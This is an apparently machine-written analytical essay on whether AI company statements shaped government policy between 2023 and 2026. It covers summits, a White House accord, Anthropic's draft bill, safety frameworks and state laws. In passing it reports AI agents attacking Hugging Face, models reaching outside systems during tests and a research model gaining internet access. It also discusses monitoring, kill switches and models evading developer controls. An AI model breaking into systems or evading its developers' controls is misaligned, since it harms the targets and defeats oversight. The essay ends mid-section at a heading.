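In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues get the US government's attention, using 247 interviews with people in and around federal health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams. The first is problems, which are conditions that officials have come to think they should act on, often after a disaster or a worrying statistic. The second is policies, the solutions that specialists pass around for years whether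 or not anyone wants them yet. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Big changes become likely when all three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so people with a favourite solution keep it ready and attach it to whatever problem opens one.

AI executives can add to the first two streams fairly easily. A warning about extinction tries to establish a problem, and a plan for a new agency adds a solution. They have less control over politics. Kingdon also warned against searching for the origin of an idea, because somebody always turns out to have had it earlier. It is more useful to ask whether a particular statement made officials act when they otherwise wouldn't have, or act differently. Four checks help:

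- **Sequence:** the statement came before officials took up the subject.
- **Citation:** officials referred to it when they explained what they were doing.
- **Recurrence:** its wording or design turned up in what they did.
- **No rival cause:** nothing else explains the change as well.

A statement that came after the change can't have caused it. A citation, or the lack of one, is weaker evidence, because politicians quote famous people for decoration and may hide the influence of an unpopular one. When a detail from the statement reappears in what a government takes up, the evidence is strongest if the detail is unusual. Ruling out other causes is hardest, because companies tend to publish when AI is already in the news.

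### One sentence and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose research underlies modern AI. Eight days later the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

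The statement preceded the announcement, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted it in a speech a week before the summit. Its wording had less visible influence. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but didn't mention extinction. The statement also contained no specific proposal that officials could have copied.

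There are strong alternative explanations. Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and his office's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the topics. A few days earlier, G7 leaders had discussed AI in Hiroshima. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in a field that ChatGPT had made famous. The subject had therefore reached him before the statement appeared, and the three executives may have helped bring it to his attention in private. That would still be company influence, but it would be little evidence of the power of public statements.

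The statement probably helped Sunak persuade people more than it helped him choose the subject. It let him quote hundreds of experts, many of whom didn't work at AI companies, instead of three chief executives he had just met. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament that September. But the Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, so the quotation doesn't show that the statement set her agenda.

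The attention also did not lead to the kind of rules one might expect for a danger on the scale of nuclear war. In the speech where he quoted the statement, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The government set up an institute to test models, and companies promised to cooperate with it.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI proposed a way to govern powerful AI as well as warning about its risks. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used their models.

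Three weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, although only member states could create one. The timing and design are consistent with OpenAI having influenced him, but the idea could also have come from others. The researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel had called for an international AI agency in The Economist in April, and many people compared AI to nuclear weapons that spring.

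Guterres then appointed a 39-member advisory body that included an OpenAI vice-president and had a Google executive as co-chair. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body declined to recommend an agency for the time being, but thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. It preferred an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but they cannot inspect a company or restrict a model.

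In Kingdon's terms, the UN had a problem and a solution but not the politics. The IAEA began work in 1957 because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it. No such agreement existed on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. At most, OpenAI helped get the UN to consider an idea for 16 months before governments chose a weaker one.

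### The White House accord of September 2026

Amodei's call to pace the frontier seems at first to have had a quicker effect. His September essay was out by the 12th (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Seventeen days later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang (Mascellino).

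Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
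3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The table compares the reported terms with what Amodei had asked for.

| Subject | Amodei's essay | The accord | Where else the idea could have come from |
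|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator; no employee-like access | OpenAI's June framework, which included yearly audits |
| Scrutiny of training | Evaluators examine training as well as finished models | Internal controls cover training | Companies' own safety frameworks |
| Shared standards | Companies in democratic countries agree on them | Regular meetings to set them | Hassabis's standards body |
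| Models that hack | A main reason for slowing down | Companies should prevent it | The hacking incidents themselves |
| Board oversight | Not among the three steps | An independent committee | Ordinary corporate auditing |
| Speed of progress | Limits, with government help | No limit | |
| Authoritarian governments | Attempts at coordination | Nothing | |

The features of Amodei's plan that appear in the accord are ones he shared with other people. Large companies already manage financial risk in much the same way as the four layers, with managers running controls, internal and outside auditors testing them, and a board committee reading the results. The most distinctive parts of his plan, employee-like access and limits on speed, are not in the accord. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the accord "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators. That is true of outside scrutiny in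 general, but an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord and miss most of what an embedded evaluator sees.

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, made a little more progress outside the accord. Around a state visit in September, the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But governments usually prepare state visits over months, so his mid-September essay is unlikely to have prompted the hotline.

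Officials didn't give Amodei the credit either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. This is weak evidence against Amodei's influence, because Basu also described him as a "MAGA bogeyman", and an administration is unlikely to thank a man its supporters dislike. The officials' own preferences are a better guide. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei had wanted the government to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, but he signed the accord anyway and told reporters that it was "a start".

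The accord says laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Two months later Amodei asked for them again, which suggests he didn't think the accord had done what he wanted.

### What else pushed Washington in 2026

By September the White House had reasons to act on AI that were unrelated to any essay. The most obvious was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to these disclosures. Basu likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking.

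The Hugging Face attack also helped to prompt Amodei's essay. If one event leads an executive to write an essay and a president to call a meeting, the essay will come shortly before the meeting even if nobody at the White House reads it. The sequence check can't distinguish that case from one in which the essay influenced the president.

Executives can still affect how people interpret an accident. People could have seen the attack as a problem for OpenAI alone, but Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. The accord puts the same duties on all six signatories, which is consistent with his advice. However, three of them had reported incidents of their own, so officials could have decided to give all six the same duties without his influence.

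The effect of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability became public in April, is harder to separate from the effect of public statements. The danger came from the model, but officials and the public learned of it largely because Anthropic announced it and restricted access. A company that controls the evidence of a problem can put that problem on the agenda by releasing the evidence, even without publishing an essay. How much influence such an announcement has depends on whether the capability is real. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two later Anthropic models, which suggests that officials took the capabilities seriously and felt free to choose a remedy Anthropic hadn't asked for.

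Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model released in July, probably weakened Amodei's case for a slowdown. With a rival at the frontier, the United States seems to have more to lose by slowing down, and Trump, according to Basu, treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The hacking incidents and Chinese competition together would lead us to expect an accord with a clause on hacking and no limit on speed, and Amodei's essay adds little to that explanation.

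### How "super intelligence" became the official term

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

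Executives had used the word "superintelligence" for years. OpenAI's 2023 proposal had it in the title, and Zuckerberg's slogan was "personal superintelligence". They took it from an older debate, best known through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The later use repeats the companies' word exactly.

The order uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) but not the meaning executives usually give it, which is a future AI far more capable than people. Under the order, SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI, including machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations. An agency could therefore have to call its spam filter super intelligence. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain that "super intelligence" in the accord meant AI. They did so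 in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which had asked governments in 2023 to take extinction seriously.

Trump gave his own reasons for the change. He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and Stanciuc found that the order cites no other consultation. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump said in December that "people are calling it that", and that some agencies still wrote "AI".

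Executives probably helped make the word "superintelligence" popular enough for Trump to adopt. But he left out the warning that usually came with it, and his use of the word makes that warning harder to express. Someone who has read on a federal website that superintelligence is already here and helps with tax forms will understand Altman and Brockman's November call for limits on superintelligence quite differently.

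### Proposals that stalled

These four cases are unusual because a government did something that resembled a company's statement. In May 2023 Altman gave the Senate a fuller plan than most. He proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. The agency would also set safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check that companies met them.

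In September 2023 two senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, took up the plan in a framework for legislation that included licensing by an independent body. By Kingdon's standards Altman had helped to move a solution onto the agenda, although Marcus had also recommended an agency at the same hearing. Congress never passed the licensing plan. In October 2023 President Biden instead ordered developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". California later used the same threshold as Biden's order in SB 53.

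Axios judged in April 2026 that executives' pitches might end up as "pipe dreams" because Congress had a history of deadlock on technology, first on privacy and social media and then on AI. Attempts to override state AI laws had repeatedly failed by then, even though the administration and much of the industry wanted them to succeed.

If companies and a president together can't get Congress to act, an essay by a chief executive who is on bad terms with the president has little chance of doing so alone. The accord didn't need a vote in Congress, so Trump could invite six people to sign it and then publish it, but without that vote it didn't bind anyone.

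### Which ideas senators repeated

Members of Congress may absorb a company's assumptions even if they ignore its proposals. Leach looked for this in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She classified the 21 witnesses by affiliation, then coded about 15 hours of testimony, roughly three lines at a time, for shared ways of understanding AI.

Her list of the 21 participants is more mixed than her description of them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Eight appear purely as industry representatives, including Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Another five were researchers with industry ties or former industry employees, including critics such as Marcus and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed. The rest were other academics, media executives and a state official. Nobody came from a trade union or a civil rights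 organisation.

Leach found three recurring narratives:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman hoped that AI might one day help to cure cancer, and admitted that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would ever happen and compared AI to a gold rush.
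- **American AI serves American values.** Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned against copying China's regulations. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open societies against the Chinese system.

Leach argues that senators took these narratives from industry, and that the narratives made alternatives look impossible or un-American. The cancer example supports her, because Blumenthal spoke after Altman and dropped Altman's qualification. In the other examples, the senators spoke before the industry witnesses. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally didn't testify until the third, in September. Coons also spoke at the first, and Gupta at the fifth. They may all have been repeating ideas that were already common.

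The narratives also constrained senators less than Leach suggests. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman had proposed licences that a government could revoke, and Blumenthal published a licensing plan within months of dismissing a pause. A person can believe that nobody will stop AI and still want to control who builds it. Outsiders can also dispute that belief. Karpf, for example, wrote that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

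Her study shows that Congress heard from a narrow group, and that some senators spoke of possible benefits as if they were facts. To establish that company witnesses caused senators to speak this way, she would need to know how the same senators talked about AI before the hearings, or how senators who hadn't attended talked about it.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics think that warnings distract governments. They argue that an executive who talks about extinction makes people worry less about harms his company might be responsible for today, such as discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

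Three online experiments, with plans registered in advance, randomly assigned a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants then said how much they worried about different dangers. If people have a fixed amount of attention to divide among dangers, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less about present harms than the others did.

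In an experiment that randomly assigned people to read different headlines, catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, while their concern about present harms remained high. Every group worried considerably more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Because the headlines were randomly assigned, differences between the groups can't be explained by who seeks out alarming news. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything available on the accord or the Bletchley summit.

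The study answers a narrower question, though, because its participants weren't officials and read only a few headlines, rather than hearing the same warning for three years. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a summit has one agenda. Hearings on extinction could displace hearings on fraud even if every senator remained equally worried about both. In 2023, more than 100 trade unions, campaigners and experts made this kind of complaint about the Bletchley summit, telling Sunak that its focus on future risks left out the people whom AI already affected.

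The hearings Leach describes, however, offer a little evidence that talk of catastrophic risk doesn't crowd out present concerns. In the year after Altman and Amodei testified about catastrophic risk, the subcommittee held one hearing on journalism and another on faked election material. Leach does argue that talk of AI's enormous benefits sidelined current harms by making them seem acceptable in return. Hoes and Gilardi included headlines about benefits, so researchers could test her idea in the same way with legislators or their staff.

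### Evidence that would settle the question

Studying only famous cases exaggerates the companies' influence, because people remember the statements that governments seemed to follow. A fair count would include every policy proposal that frontier companies published between 2023 and 2026, and compare how often governments adopted them with how often they adopted similar proposals from universities, charities and trade unions. Nobody has done this count. To use invented figures, if governments adopted 6 of 60 company proposals and 6 of 60 from the other groups, the companies would have six successes but no special influence.

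Drafts of the accord would be more useful than statistics for judging the influence of Amodei's essay. If a version from before 12 September already contained the four layers, the essay didn't produce them. If a later draft contained a limit on speed that somebody crossed out, the negotiators had considered the essay's proposal and rejected it. Under American law the public can start requesting most presidential records only five years after a president leaves office, so historians will probably have to wait until the 2030s unless somebody leaks the drafts.

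Amodei's November proposals offer a quicker test because they include an unusually specific waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Many people call for audits and testing, so if a new law required them, it would be difficult to tell who inspired it. A waiting period of that length would be much harder to explain without his influence, particularly if Congress adopted it in a month with no break-ins by AI.

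## Do the public words match the documents that bind?

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive produced four texts on what a federal law on frontier AI should contain. Amodei wrote an essay in June and a set of principles in November. Anthropic published a framework with the June essay and showed a draft bill to a few congressional offices. None of the four binds anyone, but a bill has to settle questions that an essay can leave open, so the draft is the best evidence of which rules Anthropic was prepared to accept. The table compares the four texts' proposals for dealing with a dangerous model.

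| | June essay | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | It fails "high standards of safety" | Evaluation is missing or inadequate, or the developer or evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | It crosses a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security |
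| Who could stop it | Government | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | An agency |
| What they could stop | Release | Further releases and, in extreme cases, use of a released model | Release or use | Training as well as release |
| Who evaluates | Independent testers | Evaluators with no financial interest in the developer | Evaluators who register with Commerce, and whom the developer may pay | Government or licensed third parties, plus evaluators inside the company |

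### A draft bill narrower than the framework

Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The risk had to meet the threshold in the table and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would examine each developer and its models periodically, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

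*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the draft bill. The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

The draft's requirement that Commerce go to court was consistent with Anthropic's framework, which had listed this as one possible restraint on an agency. But the draft also added new restraints. For example, if a developer released a model without an independent evaluation, an agency could have sought to bar that developer's further releases under the framework. Under the draft, the missing evaluation would not have justified blocking anything unless Commerce also showed imminent danger.

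Evaluators' findings would also have counted for less. The framework let the agency act on an evaluator's finding of significant risk alone. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft required Commerce to build its own case and the court to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court also had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of not issuing one.

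Anthropic had supported the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the choice was between developing AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Under the framework, Congress should override state laws only if it enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposed, and even then only narrowly. The draft fell short of those measures but would still have overridden all three laws.

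Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. He objected most to the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves without meeting any standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had itself warned about such "evaluator shopping" in June.

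The draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's complaint that Congress is too slow for AI. Hashim did find some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

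He also thought the draft might make a dangerous model even harder to stop, because it would have prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He saw it as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted. The timing fits that view, since Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models just after the framework came out and before the draft began to circulate. But fear of the government doesn't explain the loose rules for evaluators, which would have protected developers from their auditors.

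### Anthropic's defence and Amodei's correction

Anthropic at first stood by the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework and that Congress should act on them. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the draft more modestly (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He wrote that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He added that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that staff were still working out whether they could turn them into legal language.

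That explains why the draft had no limits on the speed of AI progress, but not why it was weaker than a framework Anthropic had been promoting since June.

Cimino conceded most on preemption. He promised new wording to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he argued that a power this large needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the power is never used. He compared the court procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law a judge can order a stop before the employer is notified, which he thinks supports taking a model down before the case is argued.

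Cimino said the damage threshold came directly from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. The numbers match, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for, and a risk need only be "foreseeable and material." Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could intervene, and required the risk to be imminent. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon over the next two years could meet California's definition without giving Commerce the power to intervene.

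Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the document's preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed and that he would join its lobbying in the coming months.

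If that account is right, Amodei's essays show his own views, and readers can't assume that Anthropic's lobbyists are asking for the same thing. Another October report, a Punchbowl story relayed by Newsquawk, also suggests a difference. It said Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company reportedly objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions. The sources were anonymous, and a company can support a blocking power in general but dislike one version of it. Even so, by these accounts Anthropic had resisted or narrowed that power twice in a month, between two essays in which Amodei asked for it.

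### OpenAI's rules for itself and its proposals for the law

OpenAI's internal rules, by contrast, were stricter than its public proposal. In June it proposed a law that would let a government body test a model but not block it. By November it had adopted internal rules that could stop its own training runs.

OpenAI's main formal document is the Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model at the highest level, Critical, could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The April 2025 version committed OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. The company paused frontier training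 and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

This is roughly what a reader of the framework would have expected, but it can't be attributed to the framework alone. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before, and a company without a written policy might also have paused.

Despite the August measures, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During that pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. In it, OpenAI said developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement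 learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is more concrete. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually probe the barriers around it. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

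Altman and Brockman's essay on human control, published twelve days later, was vaguer. They wanted the first shared check to concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that they did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass. The November document explains more about how OpenAI handles a risky model than the essay does.

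Neither text gives outsiders much they can enforce. California could act if OpenAI lied about the 35-second switch. It probably couldn't act if OpenAI removed the switch and said so, unless OpenAI had first moved the rule into its safety framework under SB 53.

### How a company's own rules become law

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same May, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. Legislators then began to require companies to publish them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviewed laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

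The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final law dropped the ban and followed SB 53 closely.

| Rules | What they take from company practice | What they add | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
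| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; a report on each new frontier model | A duty to follow the framework; incident reports within 15 days | The Attorney General, with penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, on California's pattern | Incident reports within 72 hours; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Attorney General, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
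| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety frameworks | Independent audits from 2028, with published summaries | State authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Frameworks with risk tiers; testing before release | Reports to the EU's AI Office; deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | The European Commission, through the AI Act |

Unlike the state laws, the European code applies only to companies that choose to sign it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code is formally voluntary, but the Commission approved it and plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Signatories can expect "increased trust" in return. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever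 is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, a power that neither California nor New York has given its officials.

Meta made the Seoul promise and published a framework in February 2025, but five months later it refused to sign the EU code, which also calls for one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It seems to have been more willing to write its own rules than to let the Commission hold it to common ones.

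Anthropic keeps its legally required rules and its voluntary ones in separate documents. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still calls that policy "voluntary" and lists four revisions, versions 3.1 to 3.4, the latest of which took effect in July 2026.

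A voluntary policy can lose its most important promise without any penalty. In 2023 Anthropic committed not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. Time reported that it dropped the pledge in February 2026 because its leaders thought stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. California's SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the pledge had been in the company's compliance framework, because the law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publicly explains the change. The state therefore enforces whatever the company currently promises.

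The wording of a framework also becomes a legal question once a state can enforce it, and the company that wrote the framework can leave a rule unclear and later say what it meant. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking, the level below Critical. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods.

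### Scores for the 2023 promises

The promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 have the longest track record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, reporting publicly on what models can do and labelling AI-generated content.

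OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the 16 companies averaged 52%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept the promise. The company might have guarded its weights well without saying how, which is sometimes sensible because details can help a thief. The scores therefore measure openness about conduct better than conduct itself. They also didn't predict trouble, since the highest scorer was the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face the following year. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet each commitment.

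A vague promise allowed Google to release a model before reporting on it. The White House commitments called for public reports on all new significant releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card (Google's equivalent of a system card) about three weeks later. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the day it deploys a new frontier model.

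### Warnings that carry liability

Anthropic's share prospectus warns of existential risk, much as Amodei's essays do, but it exposes the company to a kind of liability that the essays don't. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement, and an honest mistake is no defense for the company.

Anthropic repeated its public warnings to prospective investors, which is some evidence, though not strong, that they are more than publicity. The law punishes companies for omitting risks but seldom for listing too many, so lawyers include remote dangers along with likely ones. They also don't have to say how probable each risk is. In his essays, by contrast, Amodei makes judgements that could turn out wrong, such as how soon a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

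Amodei also makes promises there that a risk factor doesn't contain. He wrote in November that he believed people could build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside Anthropic can check what its leaders believe, and nine months earlier the company had removed from its own policy a promise to stop that was easier to test. The prospectus is more useful on who would decide whether to stop, because its figures on the founders' votes and the trust that elects most of the board are statements of fact for which the company is liable.

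### Which texts predict conduct

The draft bill was a far better guide than the essays to what a company will ask of lawmakers. Amodei's June essay would have led readers to expect Anthropic to push for a strong blocking power, but the draft would have let them foresee the reported dispute with the three senators.

Essays have sometimes predicted a company's own actions quite well. Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, and METR's team had begun work by mid-October. His November essay announced steps that Anthropic was already taking, including a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause the same day. These promises were specific, and outsiders could soon see whether Anthropic had kept them. Altman's matching pledge was vaguer, and OpenAI delivered less than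 he seemed to offer.

Goals with dates help for the same reason. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had at least set the criterion beforehand.

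A safety framework that a company must follow by law is probably the best predictor of the company's conduct, provided the wording is exact. Officials have a right to check it, and the company must explain any change publicly. The evidence is still thin, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. OpenAI's answer to The Midas Project also shows that an enforceable framework predicts little when the company can dispute its meaning. Where the wording is loose, a precise promise in an essay may be a better guide for a few months, until circumstances change and the company has a reason to drop it.

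## Do governments keep the last word?

A government can overrule any of these texts. So far, governments have responded to AI companies' positions in four ways. They have adopted some, as California did when it made safety frameworks compulsory. They have delegated some work, mostly testing and auditing, to private bodies. They have ignored nearly everything executives said about slowing AI down. And in August 2026 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its position on military uses of AI.

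### Anthropic's two limits on military use

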